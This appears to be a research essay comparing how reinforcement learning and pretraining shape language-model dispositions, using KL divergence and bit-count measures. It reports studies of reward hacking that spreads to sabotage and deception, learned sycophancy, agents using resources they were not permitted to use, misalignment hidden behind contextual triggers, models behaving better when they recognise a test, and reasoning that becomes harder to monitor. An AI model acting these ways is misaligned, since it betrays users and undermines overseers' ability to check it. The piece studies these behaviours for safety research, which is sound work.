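Suppose that RL only concentrated a model on its successful answers. If the base model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, each successful answer becomes 1/p times as probable and the failures disappear, so the KL divergence is log₂(1/p). For a pass rate of 1%, this is about 6.6 bits per answer, or less than a thousandth of a bit per token if the answer is 10,000 tokens long. RL can therefore take a model from almost always failing to always succeeding while hardly changing its choice of each token, on average.

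No model that always succeeds can stay closer to the base model than that. For an improvement from pass rate p to a pass rate q below 100%, the smallest possible shift is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Raising DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME competition from 15.6% to 77.9% required its outputs to shift by an average of only about 1.4 bits per answer. The actual shift was probably much larger, since its answers also became much longer. Any unintended habits would show up in the excess, which is the change that wasn't needed to raise the score.

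The distance in bits between a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning can be larger or smaller than the number of bits of information in the rewards. Suppose a base model answers in verse once in a million attempts. Whether a developer wants verse is a single yes-or-no fact, but training the model to always answer in verse moves its outputs by about 20 bits per answer. Conversely, thousands of informative scores on different problems might each change a different answer slightly, so that the distance on any one answer is small.

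### Why RL stays close to home

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used KL divergence from the base model to explain why models forget less under RL than under SFT. They taught language models and robot-control models new tasks by both methods, then tested their old abilities. At similar performance on the new task, the RL-trained models had kept much more of those abilities. The KL divergence, measured on the new task, determined how much a model forgot.

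Equally accurate models can lie at different distances from the base model. In an invented example, a base model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, using algebra in 90% of its successes and a table in the rest. RL rewards both methods, so it can reach perfect accuracy while keeping their proportions, at a distance of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. SFT on examples that all use a table reaches the same accuracy at a distance of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If the examples are in a style that the base model would produce once in a billion attempts, the accuracy is still the same but the distance is 30 bits.

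Of all the ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find those closest to the original model. "RL's Razor" names this tendency after Occam's razor. It arises because RL trains the model on its own attempts. A solution that the base model rarely writes is rarely rewarded, so training mostly strengthens the successful solutions that were already the most likely.

KL divergence predicts forgetting unusually well for this kind of research. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an R² of 0.96, meaning that KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting among the runs compared. A developer could then use it to estimate the damage to old abilities without testing them. Neither compute nor reward bits could provide the same estimate, because an SFT run and an RL run with the same KL divergence would cause about the same amount of forgetting, however much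 their compute and learning signals differed.

Models usually stay close to their base during reinforcement learning, but not always. Random rewards moved Qwen's answers a long way towards Python even though there was no task to learn, and a very long run can move a model far from its base in many small steps. Forgetting also covers only the loss of skills, so a model could forget nothing and still become less candid. The flattering adviser described earlier had moved by at most one bit per answer, which would count as a very small change on this scale, but its users would no longer get an honest opinion.

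### Nearly equal losses, unequal models

Pretraining loss can be measured in bits. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, which equals the number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model's predictions. (Researchers usually use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) Perplexity expresses the same loss as a number of equally likely choices. A loss of three bits is a perplexity of eight, because the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

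In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that the whole industry use base-model loss as a yardstick. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training it to compress a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. He published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Twelve days later Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and objected that this loss can't measure anything that RL adds.

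机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives the losses beside each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
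| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o, although its loss was 0.028 lower. GPT-4o and o1 had identical losses, which also fits the view that OpenAI built both on the same base model. o3's slightly lower loss suggests a somewhat different base or a little extra pretraining.

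RL doesn't account for all 22 points, because OpenAI's reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, and other parts of post-training changed between the models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the index scores came from tests with different settings, and the two companies measured loss on different data. Within each company, though, the pattern is too strong for such differences to explain easily. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but not a ceiling.

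Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast during that period, in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to RL.

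In 2026 the measured loss began to fall faster but the capability index showed no comparable acceleration, which reversed the earlier mismatch. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects this acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. If Ord is right, the 2026 mismatch could disappear, but the earlier one would remain because it doesn't depend on the acceleration in loss.

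The loss and the index are also only loosely connected in Anthropic's recent models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the company's strongest internal model in November, the loss fell by 0.012 and the index rose by 6.9 points.

### A limit on loss, and what it would encourage

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's internal model of November 2026 was at 0.732, and at the pace since February, reaching 0.70 would take about two and a half months.

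A limit based on loss has advantages. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and, unlike ordinary tests, doesn't run out of hard questions. It's also available before RL begins. This means it misses RL's effects, but it also gives a developer a warning while there is still time to stop.

Companies would have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models each need 900 bits to store the same passage. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses are 0.90 and 0.69 bits per token. Counting bits per character on a shared text would solve this particular problem.

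Kaplan's concern is harder to fix. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers could also make their loss look worse, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining. This would have almost no downside, since customers never use the model in that state. If the limit applied only to pretraining, a developer could take a smaller base model and apply much more RL, or move some ordinary next-token training into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements", so the objection applies fully only to a limit that relies on loss. Kaplan would add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

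Kaplan thinks total training compute is now a worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given ability, so Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, the threshold at which several American laws begin to apply.

Kaplan also thinks that a shift towards RL would be dangerous. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments (the tasks models practise on and the rules for scoring them), and that a mistake in one can make models more likely to misbehave and to pursue high scores. Kaplan traces some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. He also compares four models that entered post-training at about the same time. In automated audits, those with stronger base models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for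 Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model that most often appeared to realise it was being tested, and it may have behaved better for that reason. The four models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison bears on whether a better base model makes alignment easier. To show that heavier RL makes alignment harder, Anthropic would have to give one base model different amounts of RL and audit the results.

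## What experiments show about dispositions

Few published experiments vary the amount of RL and observe the effect on a model's character. Most keep the amount of training roughly constant and change its content. They still test the two measures well, because runs of equal size have about the same compute share and the same upper limit on information. If either quantity determined how far a disposition moves, these runs should change a model about equally.

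### Six thousand flawed programs

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general character "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

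The training was supervised fine-tuning, which corrects the model on every token, so compute share and information share nearly agree. Suppose the examples averaged 400 tokens and the base model was pretrained on ten trillion. One pass through the examples is then 2.4 million tokens, or about one part in four million of the pretraining text, and the compute share is the same. The information share is between one part in four million and one in twelve million, depending on whether the example text supplies three bits per token or one. Judging by these figures, one would not expect the model's character to change.

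The amount of training can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code requested for educational purposes, and neither made the models malicious. The educational version still contains the flaws, but the apparent reason for writing them is different. That reason seems to have determined whether the model learned something about code or about how to treat people.

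Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters, which had also been enough for RL on maths. At two bits per parameter, a rank-1 correction to one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can store about 16,000 bits, or eleven pages of text. A few such corrections can't hold the contents of thousands of examples, so they have to store something more general.

The same team released 7,049 examples of harmful medical advice and a matching set of good advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses both sets to compare adapters of several ranks with full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B, and its full title calls emergent misalignment "method-conditional". If the fine-tuning method matters as well as the examples, even a complete description of the data wouldn't be enough to determine the resulting model's character.

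Some traits need far fewer examples. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers deliberately built misaligned models to experiment on. For models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, they used about 1,000 examples to teach reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. To teach sycophancy, they used about 20 examples, repeated ten times. At 500 tokens each, 20 examples would total 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article.

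One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character and later training mostly selects among them, which takes few bits. Someone who quietly puts security holes into a customer's program is probably not a nice person in other respects, and a model trained on a great deal of writing about people could have learned this pattern.

All of this evidence comes from SFT, and RL may behave differently. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared the two as ways of teaching a model new tasks. SFT changed alignment traits more than RL with automatic checks did, especially safety, factuality and controllability. This fits the finding that RL tends to stay close to the original model, and it means that the results from insecure code need to be tested separately for RL.

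### Cheating with and without permission

Anthropic ran such a test and published it in November 2025 as *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks of the kind the company uses for its own products. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to engage in sabotage and deception in other settings. Because the model had been told about ways to cheat, the study shows what cheating leads to but not how often a model would discover it unaided.

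In another version of the training, the researchers changed the prompt to present this kind of cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating largely did not spread to sabotage and deception. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

Of the experiments on dispositions, this comparison is the hardest to explain with the two measures. A difference in behaviour between two finished models usually has many possible causes, such as different base models, tasks or amounts of RL. Here the rule for scoring an episode and the training method stayed almost the same, so the compute share and the number of bits the rewards could deliver did too. Both models also learned much the same behaviour on the coding tasks themselves. The intended difference was a short piece of text in the prompt. Thirty tokens of it would contain perhaps 90 bits by the usual estimate, and none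 of those bits came from the reward.

A plausible reason is that the policy gradient makes a successful episode more likely only in response to prompts like the one it followed. If the user asks for a working program and the model fakes the test results, the update strengthens whatever leads the model to act against a request when doing so earns reward. If the prompt allows faking, the model is complying, so the update should not strengthen a tendency to betray the user. The educational version of the insecure code may have been harmless for a similar reason.

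The changed prompt may only hide the bad tendency, not remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model trained this way could behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles those used in training. Ruling that out requires tests in many contexts, including some close to the training tasks.

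### A correct reward and a bad habit

The scoring in the Anthropic study was faulty because it rewarded cheating. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) changed a model's character with a reward that was correct throughout. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, arithmetic questions with four answer options and told it that another person had suggested one of them. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right, and the runs differed in how often the suggestion was right.

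To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked each of 512 questions twice, suggesting a different wrong answer each time. They compared how often the model chose a given wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested something else. After training with suggestions that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong one. After training with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect.

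Every run had 100 updates, each with 16 questions and eight answers per question. Each run therefore produced 12,800 scores, which carry at most 12,800 bits, and all the runs used almost the same compute. Both measures therefore lead to the same prediction for a model that believes nearly anything it is told and for one that ignores what it is told.

The result makes sense given what the reward favoured. With four options, a random suggestion is right 25% of the time, so a suggestion with that accuracy contains no information about the answer. One that is right 50% of the time is worth following for a model that is bad at arithmetic. It is more surprising that the model followed such suggestions more than half the time. As long as answers that follow the suggestion do better than the rest, each update makes them more common, and this can continue until hardly any others remain.

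Soubki and colleagues describe the process with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to study natural selection:

change in a trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, for example 1 if it follows the suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. The weight ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the answers that show the trait gain probability.

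In an invented example, 40% of a model's answers follow the suggestion, and half of these are correct. Of its other answers, 30% are correct, which makes 38% correct overall. The reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. An update that makes each correct answer 10% more likely has to make each wrong one about 6% less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one. The share of answers that follow the suggestion then rises from 40% to 40.8%. If only 10% of those answers had been correct, a similar update would have reduced their share to 39.4%.

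The equation holds exactly for traits that are visible in the answer, and sampled estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes in sycophancy. After each update, the equation can be used to attribute the change to selection, but it can't be used to forecast a whole run, because the covariance changes as the model does.

A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of a larger Qwen model during 20 updates on school maths problems. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers became weaker. These changes levelled off after about three to five updates, while the model's accuracy continued to improve, so most of the run's compute and scores came after the features had levelled off. The researchers didn't determine what the features represented, so the features may have had nothing to do with character.

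*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tests a case closer to practical use, in which an agent has to finish a task without using resources it isn't permitted to use. The original model completed the task safely in 35 of 48 attempts (72.9%). RL that rewarded only completing the task reduced this to 12 of 48 (25.0%), and RL with a simple penalty for breaking the rules raised it to 44 of 48 (91.7%). The sample is small, but the difference is very large. The model trained with the penalty also did more permitted work than the original, so it hadn't become safe by doing less.

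### What RL inherits and what it amplifies

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) cites a finding that many safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini seem to come from pretraining and SFT rather than from the RL that follows. If this were true of models in general, a tiny information share would roughly describe RL's influence on character, whatever its compute share.

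Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) agrees only in part. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, an open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens and then generated more than 100 million RL episodes, about 19 times as many as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At one bit per episode and three bits per token, RL's information share is still only about one part in 700,000. The company found that a model's behaviour after SFT helps predict its behaviour after RL, but that RL can dramatically change how common a behaviour is.

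To predict which way a behaviour will go, Reflection AI used two numbers that it could measure before RL began. One is the behaviour's prevalence π, the fraction of attempts that show it. The other is its advantage g, which is how much better those attempts score than the rest, in standard deviations within a group of attempts at the same task. The prediction is

dL/dt ≈ 2c × g × π(1 − π)

L is the logarithm of the odds π/(1 − π), t counts updates, and c is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

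The formula follows from the group comparison. Attempts that show the behaviour score g(1 − π) above the average, and the others score gπ below it. The push on each kind of attempt is proportional to how common it is times its distance from the average, so the push is +cgπ(1 − π) for attempts with the behaviour and −cgπ(1 − π) for those without it. Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula.

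A habit grows if its g is positive, shrinks if its g is negative, and stays about where SFT left it if it makes no difference to the score, however long RL continues. This could reconcile Beam with the Gemini finding, since RL would leave a safety property unchanged if no reward favoured or penalised it. Under this formula, rare habits are also slow to start. With the same advantage, a habit that appears in 1% of attempts gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them.

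Reflection AI fitted the constant on a single run. A related formula for rewards predicted how much each reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual increases. Predictions based only on the best score among several attempts had a correlation of 0.46. The formula for behaviours correctly predicted whether a bad habit would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company used such predictions to suppress needless formatting and stock templates.

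Needless formatting is very different from sabotage. The method also depends on seeing the habit before RL starts, in a few dozen groups of attempts. A habit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would probably not appear in 50 groups of 16, which is 800 attempts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces another way to measure which training pressures make traits more common, and focuses mainly on misaligned traits.

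Reflection AI also gave Beam a small amount of training meant to make it admit when it didn't know something. A correct answer scored 1, a refusal to answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had the higher expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. At first the model almost never declined to answer, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. The company therefore added examples of declining to the SFT stage, where they made up 0.03% of the tokens, and then devoted about 3% of the RL tasks to the skill.

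Before RL, letting the model reason for longer often made it overconfident. Of the questions it had declined to answer after brief reasoning, it answered 41% incorrectly after long reasoning. RL reduced this to 12%, while the model's accuracy on questions it knew the answers to stayed about the same. An earlier scoring scheme with five grades had failed because the judge inferred confidence from the wording of an answer and the model learned to exploit that.

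### Adding one per cent to the pretraining text

Changing a model's pretraining text can affect its character before any RL. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most of the material about AI removed. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

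Each test question described a situation and offered the model two actions. The misaligned action would help with almost any goal, for instance by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The researchers had written documents about similar situations for only some of the questions, so that they could use the rest to check whether the model had learned anything beyond the cases it had read about.

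| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The four models had almost identical compute and amounts of text, so measures of quantity can't distinguish the model with 51% from the one with 9%. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, perhaps because a model trained on no text about AI in such situations hasn't learned what a good system would do.

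The effect persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues gave every model the same SFT, on about 4 billion tokens, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers without generating new attempts. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

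In one comparison, however, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned after the same further training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Later training can therefore reverse the effect of some pretraining text, so the contributions of the stages can't simply be added up.

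The timing of the good examples mattered more than their volume. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of them only at the end of base-model training, the finished model made 15.2% misaligned choices. When they spread about eleven times as many tokens throughout base-model training, the rate was 13.2%. By the usual estimate, 500 million tokens supply 1.5 billion bits, nearly 300 times the maximum that R1-Zero's rewards could have provided. Much of that is repetition, since the full collection contained roughly 2,800 documents for each situation.

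This bears only indirectly on RL, because Tice and colleagues didn't train any of their models by RL with automatic checks. Nobody knows whether the effect of the good examples would survive such training. The team did test for emergent misalignment, and found that billions of tokens about well-behaved AI didn't protect a model from it when the model was later trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples.

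### Which stage makes a model harder to monitor

Much of what developers know about their models' dispositions comes from reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Monitorability is how well this reading can reveal, for example, that a model is about to do harm. It is at risk if a model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, or if it can change how its visible reasoning looks when asked to, an ability called controllability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces these two abilities to different stages of training.

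The study found that base models with lower perplexity can do more without visible reasoning, and so can some newer architectures. RL and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their visible reasoning.

A developer could therefore keep RL's share small by improving its pretraining and still get a model whose thinking is harder to follow. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a LessWrong post by draganover, collects further evidence that lower perplexity reliably lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, and calls on all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. If the relationship holds, Pachocki's proposed limit on loss would also restrain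 models' ability to work without written reasoning, which a limit on RL compute wouldn't do.

The effect of RL on controllability is less clear. In March 2026 OpenAI had reported that controllability falls quickly with more post-training, and The Decoder describes the drop as more than tenfold during RL with automatic checks. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the November result is only that RL can raise controllability. But someone who knew a model's RL compute share and nothing about its tasks couldn't tell whether its controllability had risen or fallen.

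RL can also make a model's written reasoning strange. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that RL with automatic checks allows the language of a model's reasoning to drift without limit, whereas SFT does not. In the paper's experiments, drift arose specifically on new kinds of reasoning task, where the base model couldn't already produce the required behaviour. Drift can also happen on tasks the base model can already do, since the Qwen model that drifted into gibberish on the sail problem could sometimes solve it from the start.

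Koller also proves that limiting drift limits the expected reward, and infers that at the frontier monitorability can't improve without reducing performance. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they add a training stage that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, which is how many bits reading one provides about the other. In three test models with degraded reasoning, this restored most or all of the lost monitorability. The two results concern different things, since a model can reason in odd language that still determines its answer. A separate repair stage might also work where a restraint during RL would reduce performance too much, but this would have to be tested on the new and difficult tasks Koller has in mind.

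### Dose and effect

The table lists the amount of training and the change in behaviour for the experiments with the clearest results. The last column shows what happened when researchers changed the content of the training. The bit counts assume one bit per score, one bit per token of SFT text and three bits per token of pretraining text.

| Experiment | Amount of training | Effect | Effect with different content |
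|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | SFT on 6,000 flawed programs, perhaps 2.4 million bits | malicious answers to unrelated questions | no such effect with secure code |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | RL on coding tasks, the same in both versions | cheating spread to sabotage and deception | largely prevented by a changed prompt |
| Soubki and colleagues | RL with 12,800 scores, at most 12,800 bits | followed almost every wrong suggestion | almost no effect when suggestions were rarely right |
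| *Shortcuts and Boundaries* | RL on agent tasks | safe completion fell from 72.9% to 25.0% | rose to 91.7% with a penalty for violations |
| Reflection AI | 3% of RL tasks, after 0.03% of SFT tokens | refusals that turned into errors fell from 41% to 12% | not tested |
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens in pretraining, about 16 billion bits | misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | rose to 51% with badly behaved AI |

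The largest and smallest amounts of training in the table, measured in bits, differ by a factor of more than a million, yet both produced a large change. The rows measure different traits on different scales, so they can't be used to plot how the effect varies with the amount of training. Experimenters also tend to publish the amounts that worked, so the table shows how little training can be enough, but not how often that much training has no effect.

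Most of the models are small. The sycophancy experiment used a model with half a billion parameters, and the pretraining experiment used one with 6.9 billion. A model of that size can't carry out a complicated deception even if it is disposed to, so Tice and colleagues measured which action it picks in a short written scenario, not whether it would carry the action out. Larger models present another problem, since they may recognise a staged test and behave better in it.

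None of these experiments varies RL compute over several orders of magnitude while measuring traits such as honesty or willingness to sabotage. The closest experiments concern monitoring. The controllability experiment tracks one ability over the course of RL training, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* examines how monitorability changes with the amount of RL, pretraining and reasoning time.

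A direct test would start several RL runs from one base model, with the same mixture of tasks, and stop them at 1%, 10% and 100% of pretraining compute. A second set of runs would use the same number of scores but much longer episodes, which would raise the compute share without changing the number of bits. Auditing both sets could show which measure, if either, tracks the change in the models' character.

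## What each measure implies for the evolution analogy

Until someone runs a test of that kind, the dispute over the evolution analogy rests largely on inference, and compute share and information share lead to opposite conclusions. The weak part of each inference is its premise about where a model's motives come from.

### Two arguments and their premises

The argument from compute has three premises:

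1. Natural selection works through one crude result per life, and RL works through one score per episode.
2. A growing part of training compute goes to RL.
3. The more of a model's training works as natural selection does, the more its motives will depart from the aim of training, as human motives depart from spreading genes.

If all three hold, the evolution analogy is gaining force. The argument from information needs only two premises:

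1. Almost all the bits in a model's training signals still come from human text.
2. A model's motives come mainly from whatever supplied most of its bits.

If both hold, the growth of RL has added little to the analogy.

Developers' figures support the claim that RL's compute share has grown. However, compute doesn't measure how much selection has occurred, since longer episodes use more compute without adding any scores. An elephant eats far more in its life than a mouse does, but that doesn't make natural selection stronger in elephants. Selection acts when some animals leave more offspring than others, and mice go through many more generations in a century than elephants do.

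Someone making this argument could count scored episodes instead of FLOPs, but would then have to explain why a few million scores should matter more than trillions of tokens of text. The same question arises when influence is measured by information share.

The argument from information share has a more reliable premise, because RL's share of the bits is so small that even large errors in the estimate would leave it small. Its weak step is inferring that RL therefore has little influence on a model's motives. The 20 examples that taught a model sycophancy supplied almost none of its knowledge about flattery, but they changed which of its abilities it used.

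People on both sides also point out that RL's scores are sparse, which some take as a sign that RL is too weak to matter and others as a sign that it resembles evolution. The scores may be sparse, as both sides say. Natural selection also provides very few bits of information per generation, and it produced eyes and brains because it acted over a very long time.

A rough comparison of rates puts RL between natural selection and pretraining, but closer to natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares credit natural selection with a "handful" of bits per generation, taken here as five. One of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's updates used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so at one bit per attempt it could supply at most 512 bits, about 100 times as much as a generation of selection. A million tokens of pretraining text could supply about three million bits, about 6,000 times the update's maximum.

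### The genome as a counterexample

People usually cite the human genome against the inference that a low share of bits means low influence. The genome has about three billion bases, each one of four letters, so it holds at most six billion bits, two per base, and less information than that because much of the sequence is repetitive.

A person takes in far more than that. If the senses delivered only a million bits a second, six billion bits would arrive in 100 minutes. It is harder to estimate how much the brain keeps. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years. If each update stored five bits, a person would have learned as much by age 20 as the whole genome can hold.

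Yet the genome is a large part of why people get hungry, fear heights and love their children. So human motives don't simply come from whatever supplied most of the bits, and there is no obvious reason to assume that language models' motives do.

This refutes a premise, but it doesn't show that RL has a large influence. The genome has so much influence because it builds the brain, including the circuits that make sugar pleasant and burns painful, before the brain has learned anything. A child who enjoys sugar then learns thousands of facts about kitchens, shops and parents, and uses them to get sweets. RL, by contrast, usually comes late and adjusts a model that has already learned languages, mathematics and a great deal about people in pretraining.

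The absolute numbers don't support the comparison either. The genome holds six billion bits, over a thousand times the most that R1-Zero's scores could have supplied and about 60 times the limit for Reflection AI's Beam. Only part of the genome concerns drives, and nobody knows how large that part is.

RL can still do harm even though it acts late. Further training on a few thousand flawed programs changed the character of fully trained chat models. The order of the stages is also not always clear, because developers put records of old RL episodes into the mid-training of new models, so one model's RL can come before much of another model's learning.

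The scoring rules may be a better counterpart to the genome. A developer's checking program determines what RL rewards, just as the genome determines much of what a brain finds rewarding. The program may be only a few pages long, and it exists before the first episode. In this analogy, RL corresponds to what a person learns from pleasure and pain during life, and the relevant question is how well people's learned values match the things that rewarded them. Pope thinks this comparison is much more informative than the comparison with evolution.

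### Random mutations and computed changes

Natural selection combines sparse feedback with mutations that arise without regard to their usefulness. Most mutations do nothing or do harm, and selection can only keep the few that help.

A policy gradient also depends on chance, but the random variation is in the model's attempts at a task, not in its weights. The policy gradient computes a change to the weights that a mutation would have to find by luck. In a model with four billion weights, typically only about 1/63,000 of a random step's length lies along any given direction, such as the one that improves the score fastest.

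Even so, there is a mathematical argument that mutation and selection amount to gradient descent. Let ε be a small random mutation of all the weights, with variance σ² in each weight and no preferred direction. It changes the fitness f by about ε · ∇f, where the gradient ∇f lists how strongly fitness responds to each weight. Suppose that the mutation survives with probability a + b(ε · ∇f), so that better mutations survive more often. The average change in one round is then

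average of ε × (a + b(ε · ∇f)) = bσ²∇f

The term containing *a* disappears because mutations in opposite directions cancel. The remainder points along the gradient, so on average the weights move as they would under gradient descent.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in the limit of small mutations, training a neural network by random mutation is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) shows that, in the same limit, a simple genetic algorithm follows a clipped version of gradient descent with noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

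Applying such results to living things requires several assumptions that biology violates. One is that fitness is a fixed function, but it changes with climate, parasites and competition. Another is that genes vary continuously, but DNA has four discrete letters. The simplest versions also leave out sex, which mixes genes from two parents, and large populations in which many mutations spread at once.

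Critics also argue that, even if the assumptions held, the result would show little about what two procedures that favour improvements have in common. When mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any such procedure will follow it on average. The result also describes the average of many runs, whereas a single lineage keeps all its noise.

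The equivalence also doesn't cover what changes, which is the genes in evolution and the model's own weights in training. The mathematics does show that random mutation can lead, on average, to the same place as computed changes. Experiments are needed to measure how much unhelpful change it accumulates along the way.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Researchers can now measure this on language models. An evolution strategy makes N copies of a model, adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original towards the copies that did well:

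new weights = old weights + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here ε₁ is the noise added to the first copy, Z₁ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the size of the step. No one computes how any weight should change. Like biological evolution, the method searches by random mutation, though it differs in that all the copies contribute to a single successor and a developer chooses the test.

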